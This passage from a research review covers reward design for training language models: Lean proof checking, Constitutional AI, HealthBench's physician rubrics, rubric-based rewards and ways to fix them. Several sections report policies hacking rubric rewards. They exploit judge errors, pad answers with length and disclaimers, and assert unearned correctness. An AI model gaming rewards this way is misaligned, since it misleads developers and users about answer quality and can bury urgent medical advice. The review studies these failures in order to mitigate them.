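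For the other theorems, someone still had to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. In mid-November, the Xena post reported that nobody had done these checks systematically, though its writer had no reason to expect them to fail.

Some of the checks are easy. One of the most important papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses mathlib's definition of the function, so a specialist can check it quickly. Lean now checks the paper's 199-page proof line by line instead of a person.

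Running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false statement. Such bugs are rare, but training against Lean would reward a policy for finding them.

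### Whether a result matters

A formal proof does not make a theorem interesting or explain why it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knew the results were true until he had studied them and convinced himself.

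Mathematicians disagree about the value of the October release. Leech and colleagues call the day of the release perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. They count 90 solutions among the top 500 open problems, though AI systems drew up that ranking. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The dispute is about what mathematics is for, so counting solved problems or checked proofs cannot settle it.

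Formal libraries involve similar choices. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome translating all of mathematics into Lean but fear that a rushed effort would do lasting damage. Lean would accept a definition that is correct but awkward to use, and everything later built on it would inherit the awkwardness.

The same limit applies to training. If a policy could choose which statements to prove and received a reward for every proof that Lean accepted, it would earn the most reward by proving many easy theorems. DeepSeek avoided this by using competition problems, which mathematicians had already selected because they were hard and worth solving.

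## Rubrics based on medical expertise and used as rewards

Most medical questions don't have answers that are simply right or wrong, the way a proof is either valid or not, however hard it is to check. If someone asks whether to worry about a headache, many different answers would be good, and an answer can be right about the likely cause but leave out the symptoms that call for an ambulance. Rules that check whether a response matches a reference answer are therefore of little use, so developers rely on rubrics instead.

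### Written principles applied by a model

An early version of this approach used a few general principles for all prompts. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic wanted a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why. Their crowdworkers had previously rewarded evasive answers, so models trained on those judgements often refused to discuss controversial questions. The researchers replaced the crowdworkers' judgements about harm with about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

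The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad advice, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its own answer using a principle, rewrote the answer, and repeated this with other principles drawn at random. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers, then had it write pairs of new answers. A model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, while still using people's comparisons for helpfulness.

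At any level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. But the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which probably favoured the new model.

Bai and colleagues also argued that people can read a short list of principles but cannot summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should rewrite them. Anthropic still trains on a constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), it uses the version published in January 2026 to produce training data and rank answers.

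A principle that favours the less harmful answer works only if the judge can tell which answer is less harmful. Most people can see what is wrong with breaking into a wifi network, but judging a dose of insulin takes medical knowledge. A rubric can supply that knowledge by stating the correct dose.

### How physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of models' answers to health questions. It built the test with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

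Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, illustrates the method with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. An answer gains seven points for explaining how to monitor her safety, six for addressing her fear of needles, five for explaining why people need insulin, and four for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses eight points for inventing clinical information and two for being too technical. A model judges separately whether the answer meets each criterion.

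Across the whole test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 16% context, such as whether the answer asks for missing information. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

Good advice also depends on where the patient lives. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench does not cover China's own medical guidelines, and therefore uses 75,000 criteria that physicians curated for 2,500 cases based on Chinese practice. To avoid depending on one physician's view, *EvidenceAgentBench* instead takes its expected conclusions from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies.

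HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and covers questions from clinicians. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), each with its own physician-written rubric. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists three uses: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review. If one physician forgot an important criterion or added a personal preference, the others could correct it. This reduces the risk of errors but doesn't eliminate it, since three engineers per problem had missed many unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified.

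Physicians who answered HealthBench's questions without AI scored 13%, compared with 49% for the models of April 2025, according to figures that Inspect Evals reproduces. One possible reason is that the rubrics reward coverage, and a busy doctor may write a short, correct answer that omits many of the points they list. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. But the rubrics do not seem to explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access.

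OpenAI says there that physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and that it turns their feedback into rubrics. It describes the rubrics as a way to measure progress and does not say whether it also trains on them.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric score can serve as a reward without much change. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula:

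reward = sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria / sum of all the weights

These rubrics phrase each fault as something to avoid, so an answer that avoids a fault weighted −4 earns 4 points. Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a two-month-old baby. The rubric assigns +5 to advising urgent medical care, +3 to explaining how to take the baby's temperature, and −4 to suggesting aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that advises urgent care and does not suggest aspirin, but says nothing about taking the temperature, earns 5 + 4 = 9 of 12 points, or 0.75.

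HealthBench calculates the score differently. It subtracts the points for any faults and divides by the positive points alone, here 5 + 3 = 8:

| Answer | *Rubrics as Rewards* | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care only | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Advises urgent care, explains temperature, suggests aspirin | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Advises urgent care, suggests aspirin | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
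| Says nothing useful or harmful | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |

GRPO would train the model the same way with either column, even though the scores look quite different. For any one question, the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

The weights, by contrast, can change what the policy learns, so whoever sets them has to know how serious each mistake is. If the penalty for suggesting aspirin were only two points, the answer in the second row would earn 8 of 10 points and the answer in the first row 7. Training would then favour an answer that suggests aspirin over one that merely omits the advice on taking a temperature.

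### Training on rubrics that a model wrote

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI wanted to train on many more rubrics than physicians had written. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions from existing datasets, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. Each model saw the reference answer, which stood in for an expert, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Stronger language models, rather than experts, had written some of the reference answers.

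One question concerns a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The reference answer puts his bicarbonate deficit at 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly could harm him. The rubric rewards the right formula, the cautious dose, the reason for caution and several smaller points.

The researchers gave a weight of 1.0 to criteria that the model had labelled essential, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to faults. An answer that uses the right formula and the patient's data but recommends the full 780 without a warning would earn 1.7 of the 5.3 points available, or 32%. A physician might well prefer an answer that declines to suggest a dose and refers the patient to a specialist, but that answer would earn 17%, and only for avoiding the listed fault.

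Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several ways of producing the reward:

- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without further guidance.
- The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer.
- The judge applies the same four general criteria to every question, such as whether the answer is concise.
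- The judge checks each criterion in the question's own rubric, and a program adds up the weights.
- The judge reads the question's own rubric and then gives one rating from 1 to 10.

Giving one rating after reading the rubric worked best. Compared with unguided ratings, this method raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. Both figures are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. The method also had a small but consistent advantage over ratings based on the reference answer. The general criteria did worse than the question-specific ones because they missed what mattered in each case.

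GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' HealthBench answers, using the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain there may reflect habits that this grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain on it is better evidence that the model had learned some science.

The rubrics also made weak judges more useful. The policy scored 22.0% on a medical test when trained with unguided ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 26.7% when that judge was given a rubric. The second score was also higher than the 25.3% achieved with unguided ratings from GPT-4o-mini. A small model may be unable to work out the right dose of bicarbonate, but it can check whether an answer states the dose in the rubric.

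### What the reference answers contributed

To compare model-written rubrics with physicians' own, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
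| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on model-written rubrics worked about as well as training on the physicians' rubrics if the model writing them had seen a reference answer. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test rubrics, which should have favoured training on their criteria. It suggests that a model can take over the work of turning an expert's answer into a rubric. The medical knowledge still came from people, since clinicians had vetted the ideal answers that HealthBench supplies for most of its conversations.

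The same kind of expert answer was much less useful as an example to copy. A model fine-tuned to imitate these answers scored 20.4%.

Rubrics written without reference answers led to a score 3.9 points lower. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial for writing good rubrics. They also report that even the weakest rubrics significantly outperformed ratings based on a reference answer, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points.

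Their other results somewhat weaken the case for reference answers. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 34.2%, close to the result with the physicians' rubrics. The researchers used slightly more training conversations in that comparison, so the scores are not exactly comparable. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might write good criteria for common conditions without help. That would not show that it could do the same for rare conditions, where its knowledge is more likely to be wrong.

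Experts may add more to a rubric by listing faults than by listing what a good answer should include. Removing all the faults listed in the model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model had chosen the wrong faults, because predicting which mistakes will be common or dangerous often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. They did not test this by having physicians write the faults.

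### How often a group of answers gives no signal

Rubrics also help GRPO by producing fewer of the uniform groups from which it learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail check, the share of such groups depends on how hard the question is. Suppose each answer to a question passes with probability p, independently of the others, and the policy samples G answers. All of them pass with probability p × p × ..., or pᴳ, and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Both cannot happen at once, so

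chance of no signal = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that all eight answers fail is 92% at a success rate of 1%, 43% at 10%, and under 1% at 50%. Sampling 16 answers instead of eight would cut the 43% to 19% but take twice the compute.

A graded reward can separate answers that all fail, because some are closer to success than others. This was the reasoning behind the query-rewriting study at Vanguard, in which Bansal and colleagues gave the experts' four criteria these weights:

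- The rewrite keeps the meaning of the question (0.35).
- It keeps important names, dates and numbers (0.25).
- It adds terms that narrow the search (0.25).
- It is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. A rewrite that gets 2 for meaning, 1 for names, 0 for narrowing terms and 2 for form scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.625. Four criteria with three levels each allow 81 combinations, so eight rewrites are much less likely to tie than under a pass-or-fail check.

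The researchers combined this score with a graded measure of how well the search worked. The combined reward gave a usable signal in about 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward and 41% for the graded search measure alone. The rubric therefore added little signal and mainly influenced the direction of training.

The formula also understates how many groups can give no signal under a pass-or-fail reward. The queries in this study succeeded about 80% of the time. If every question had that success rate, 83% of the groups would have given a signal, but only 6.5% did. Questions vary in difficulty, and most here seem to have been either easy or nearly impossible. All eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups, which suggests that all eight succeeded in about three quarters. A graded reward helps with easy questions too, because it distinguishes a rewrite that puts the right document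 first from one that puts it tenth.

To check that the policy had not merely learned to get high scores from the judge, Bansal and colleagues had two other models, which never saw the rubric, rate the search system's final answers. Their average rating rose only slightly, from 0.743 to about 0.755, but both models rated the results of training with the rubric higher. Rubric weights from 15% to 45% of the reward gave similar results.

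Grading a hundred examples takes little work, but it gives a few people a lot of influence. The researchers warn that the trained model can inherit any blind spot in the experts' judgements.

### What two medical experts thought of generated criteria

Few studies have asked experts to check the criteria that models write. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) did so in *ConRub-Med* while trying to make such criteria more reliable. They had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria that made the same point, and the researchers kept only points that all three models had proposed.

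Two medical experts then reviewed 136 criteria produced this way and 136 written by a single model, all for the same 17 questions. They did not know which were which. The table gives each expert's approval rate:

| Property of the criterion | Single model | All three models |
|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5% and 98.5% | 100% and 100% |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8% and 86.0% | 99.3% and 99.3% |
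| Tests only one thing | 88.2% and 89.0% | 83.1% and 86.0% |
| Does not repeat another criterion | 97.8% and 93.4% | 95.6% and 90.4% |
| All four | 76.5% and 72.8% | 79.4% and 78.7% |

Even a single model rarely wrote a medically wrong criterion. More often, it wrote one that was true but would not materially improve the answer, and requiring agreement between models removed nearly all of these. The other differences, including the one in the last row, could be due to chance.

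The experts in the audit judged only the criteria on each list, not whether the list left out something important, which is the error a reader is least likely to notice. The method may make omissions more common, because it discards any point that only one or two of the models produced, and this could easily include a rare but dangerous diagnosis. To test for omissions, experts would have to write their own lists before seeing the models' lists, and then compare the two.

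Zhu and colleagues found that the agreed criteria worked better as rewards. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 32.7% on the hardest HealthBench conversations after training on them, compared with 23.6% to 26.0% after training on a single model's criteria. These results come from only one run for each set of criteria, and the agreed criteria also lowered the policy's instruction-following score from 87% to 45%.

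A yes-or-no judgement gives zero both to an answer that omits a drug's dose and to one that gets it wrong. The researchers then changed the scoring so that a correct statement earned +1, an omission 0 and an error −1, and the score rose to 36.4%. Zhu and colleagues weighted all criteria equally, so a fatal dose lost as many points as a wrong date. The physicians' rubrics for HealthBench can give a larger penalty to a more dangerous error.

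Good criteria also depend on a judge that applies them correctly. In one case from the study, the correct answer to a question about radiation was 2.14 millirem per hour, and the rubric required that value. One response gave it, while another treated the hourly rate as a rate per second, multiplied it by 3,600 and gave 7,690. The judge marked both as meeting all seven criteria, so both received full marks. Whenever a whole group of responses tied, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare pairs directly, and in this case it picked the correct response whichever came first.

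## Medical and science rubrics that models learned to satisfy without improving

The judge in the radiation example gave full marks to an answer that was thousands of times too high. A policy can learn to exploit such mistakes if they follow a pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies earned credit through a judge's errors. They also found that the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good, a problem that even a perfect judge would not solve.

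### One judge for training and three for checking

Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The questions came with model-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a single judge marked as met. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

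A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were not part of the reward, so training did not push the policy to exploit the panel's weaknesses. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of verdicts in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

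Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly marked 20 equally weighted criteria as met and the whole panel rejected eight of them, the share would be 40%.

| Field and training judge | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
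|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | stayed between 19% and 28% |

False credits can make up a growing share of new credits even if the weak judge is as accurate as before, because the policy runs out of real improvements to make. Similarly, wrong answers receive a larger share of the rewards on harder tasks. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was gaining reward without meeting more of the criteria.

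On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge similarly improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. That decline is about a fifth of the gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues, who report these scores, describe it as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

All these policies were small. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models wrote better answers but exploited the judge just as much. Models much larger than these may behave differently.

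Because a panel of models can also be wrong, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of the credit that the panel rejected in runs using that judge may have been deserved. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained to earn high scores from a similar model.

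### How an answer earns credit it does not deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Nearly all fell into three types of similar size. The examples here are invented, and concern someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks about using ibuprofen for back pain:

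| Judge's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts part of a criterion as all of it | 36.0% | Advises against ibuprofen and suggests a safer painkiller | Advises against ibuprofen but suggests nothing else |
| Counts something implied as stated | 34.6% | Warns that taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding | Says to ask a doctor before combining them |
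| Counts a related idea as the right one | 29.4% | Advises urgent care for black stools, a sign of internal bleeding | Advises urgent care for severe back pain |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more answers that triggered these types of error and does not seem to have discovered new ones.

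In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy's answers increasingly included claims that they were correct or met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. The judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. A keyword search late in training flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers, though some of the claims may have been true.

### What the rubric left out

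To look for problems other than judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy had got worse:

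| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have influenced the result. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but the researchers chose it, and no physicians or patients made the same comparison.

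*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers better evidence because it used physician-written criteria that were not part of the model's training. These criteria concern whether an answer gets the main decision right for the person asking. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. In this study too, a model judged whether the answers met the criteria.

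### Why long answers win

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from their rubrics by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or clear formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer regardless of the details of the case.

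Rubrics tend to reward correct facts more reliably than they penalise errors, because a writer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might make. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of earning one point and a 5% chance of containing an error that should lose three. If the rubric penalised every error, adding the sentence would lower the score by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 points on average. If the rubric lists only one in ten of the possible errors, adding it raises the average score by 0.10 − 0.015 = 0.085 points, so training favours longer answers.

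The trained policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. As the answers to a given question met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the additional errors seem to have come from making more claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of having no errors, and an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these correlations do not prove that the rubrics caused the errors.

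The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. When the panel repeated its comparison on HealthBench, its choices with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of questions, up from 27.8% with the RubricHub rubrics. The questions also differ, so the physicians' attention to faults may explain only part of the improvement. But the result fits Gunjal and colleagues' suggestion that predicting dangerous mistakes takes an expert.

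### Better judges and earlier stopping

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on a seven-point scale. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge, which still applied an incomplete rubric, was preferred to the original model on only 37.6% of questions.

It may also reward length. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2026), the share of answers reaching a limit of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97% after training with GPT-OSS-120B, which was also Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge. In another of that paper's runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, penalising length directly more than halved the average length and slightly raised the HealthBench score.

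A developer could also stop training before the policy gets worse, but the reward does not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that does, without needing a panel. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the policy does not see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it, and once the difference stops shrinking, training is no longer helping.

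In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the signal peaked would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the reward peaked. The benefit is small, and the signal cannot be used to detect what the rubric omits, because it measures only how closely the policy's normal answers resemble those the policy writes to satisfy the rubric.

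Even stopping early may be too late to prevent that second problem. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical runs, the score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 55.8% to 35.9% within the first 50 steps.

### Changing the rubric or how it is scored

Developers can try to fill gaps in a rubric as policies exploit them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review, describes how DR Tulu, a model trained to write research reports, was given new negative rules whenever its developers' system detected an exploit during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly uses the policy's errors to revise criteria while keeping the rubric's original aims. These methods depend on detecting the exploit, and if the model that revises the rubric misses the same errors as the judge, neither will detect a plausible but false medical claim. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead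 repairs rubrics before training begins, but this approach has the same limitation.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but ignores a random selection of them at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The same selection applies to all answers to a question, which keeps their scores comparable. For an 8-billion-parameter model, omitting about half the criteria raised the average score from a stronger judge late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. This slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method.

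*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy miss the most important advice and make up the points with minor advice. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points out of 100, while naming an additional rubric item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3.

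They then changed the scoring without changing a word of the criteria:

| How the training reward was calculated | Score on the physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1% |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0% |
| Same sum, half the maximum length | 27.1% |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9% |
| One overall rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7% |

The last row fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating worked better than adding up criteria. The researchers' own method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It reached 36.8%, still far below the untrained model, because the model could still earn points from other groups by adding material. Fine-tuning the model on selected example answers raised the score to 66.3% but lowered its medical exam score by 5.7 points.

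Some criteria do not need a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns questions about images, a model extracts a value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. A check like this would have caught the wrong radiation dose. Yu and colleagues also give no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion, however many minor ones it meets, but somebody still has to know which criteria are essential.

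### Dropping criteria on which judges are unreliable

Judges do not always give the same answer the same score. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra grade 100 answers four times each, and the total score varied for 24 of them. If a judge marks a criterion almost at random, GRPO will still train the model on the resulting score differences as if they reflected differences in quality.

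To prevent this, Yin and colleagues have the judge grade each of 16 answers five times. For every criterion, they estimate how much the answers really differ in their chance of passing (the variance between answers) and how much repeated grades of one answer vary (the variance within answers). Then

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance within answers / 5)

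Suppose half of all the grades on a criterion are passes. If the judge nearly always passes some answers and nearly always fails others, the variance might be 0.20 between answers and 0.05 within repeated grades of the same answer, which gives a reliability of 0.20 / 0.21, or 95%. If every answer passes about half the time, the variances might be 0.01 and 0.24, and the reliability is 17%. The method drops a criterion unless there is at least a 55% chance that its reliability is at least 50%, but it keeps criteria with very large weights so that noisy grading doesn't lead it to drop a vital one.

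Compared with averaging the same five grades and keeping every criterion, this raised the HealthBench score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 69.7% to 74.3%. The choice of criteria mattered, because dropping the same share at random lowered the smaller policy's score to 43.1%. Raising the threshold from a 55% chance to 70% removed about a quarter of the criteria and lowered the score to 44.6%.

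GPT-OSS-120B was the judge both in training and in these tests, so Yin and colleagues also asked human experts to compare answers from the two versions of the smaller policy, without telling them which policy had written which. The experts preferred the policy trained with the new method on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the other on nine, with 19 ties. On 100 finance and law questions from the PRBench benchmark, they preferred the policy trained with the new method on 79 and the other on 18, with three ties.

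A second expert comparison is harder to interpret. Two experts graded the criteria on a sample of training answers, or marked them to be dropped, and a third settled disagreements. On PRBench, the experts agreed with 72.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary verdicts and 95.9% of the new method's decisions. The share of verdicts that confused a pass with a fail fell from 27.8% to 1.8%. But the method dropped only about 15% of the verdicts, so dropping them cannot explain the whole 26-point fall. The judge's other verdicts or the experts' labels must also have differed, and Yin and colleagues do not explain how.

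Disagreement between different judges can serve a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 30.7% on HealthBench, lower than one trained on DeepSeek's ratings alone. When they also excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 34.7%, slightly above the score with the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so an expert might not notice a difference this small.

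Neither method can detect an error that judges make consistently. If a judge always accepts "ask your doctor" as a warning about bleeding and always rejects answers without it, the criterion will look perfectly reliable. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, removing the randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

Dropping criteria also cannot add one that is missing from the rubric. The experts in the blind comparison chose between two policies both trained on rubrics, so their preference shows that the new method improved that training. They did not see answers from the untrained model, which Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had preferred.

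## Psychiatrists and physicians who disagree about good answers

When two of Yin and colleagues' experts graded an answer differently, a third expert decided the grade. That works well if one of the two made a mistake. If both were competent but wanted different things from an answer, the third expert only adds another opinion, and the reward depends on who graded it. Two studies published in 2026 examined such disagreements in medicine. One found stable differences of outlook among psychiatrists, while the other found that grades depended very little on which physician gave them.

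### Three psychiatrists grade the same answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The problems ranged from mild to severe, and the messages from vague hints to plain statements. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric and discussing their differences. They then worked separately, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and graded every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, the severity of any potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explains the limits of an AI and recommends professional help.

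The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Reliability is 1 if all raters always give an answer the same grade, and near 0 if grades give almost no information about the answer. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Across all grades it was 0.27, so 73% of the variation came from the raters or from chance.

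Reliability can be low even when raters give similar grades, if the answers differ little in quality. On average, a grade was only about half a point from the mean of the three. If the answers' true quality has a variance of 0.1 and everything else adds 0.3, reliability is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Adding some terrible answers could raise the variance in true quality to 0.9 and reliability to 0.75, though the raters would agree no better than before. Low reliability among similar answers still matters for training, because the answers that GRPO compares may also differ only slightly.

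The psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad answer could do the most damage. Their grades differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for answers about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed as much about answers on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

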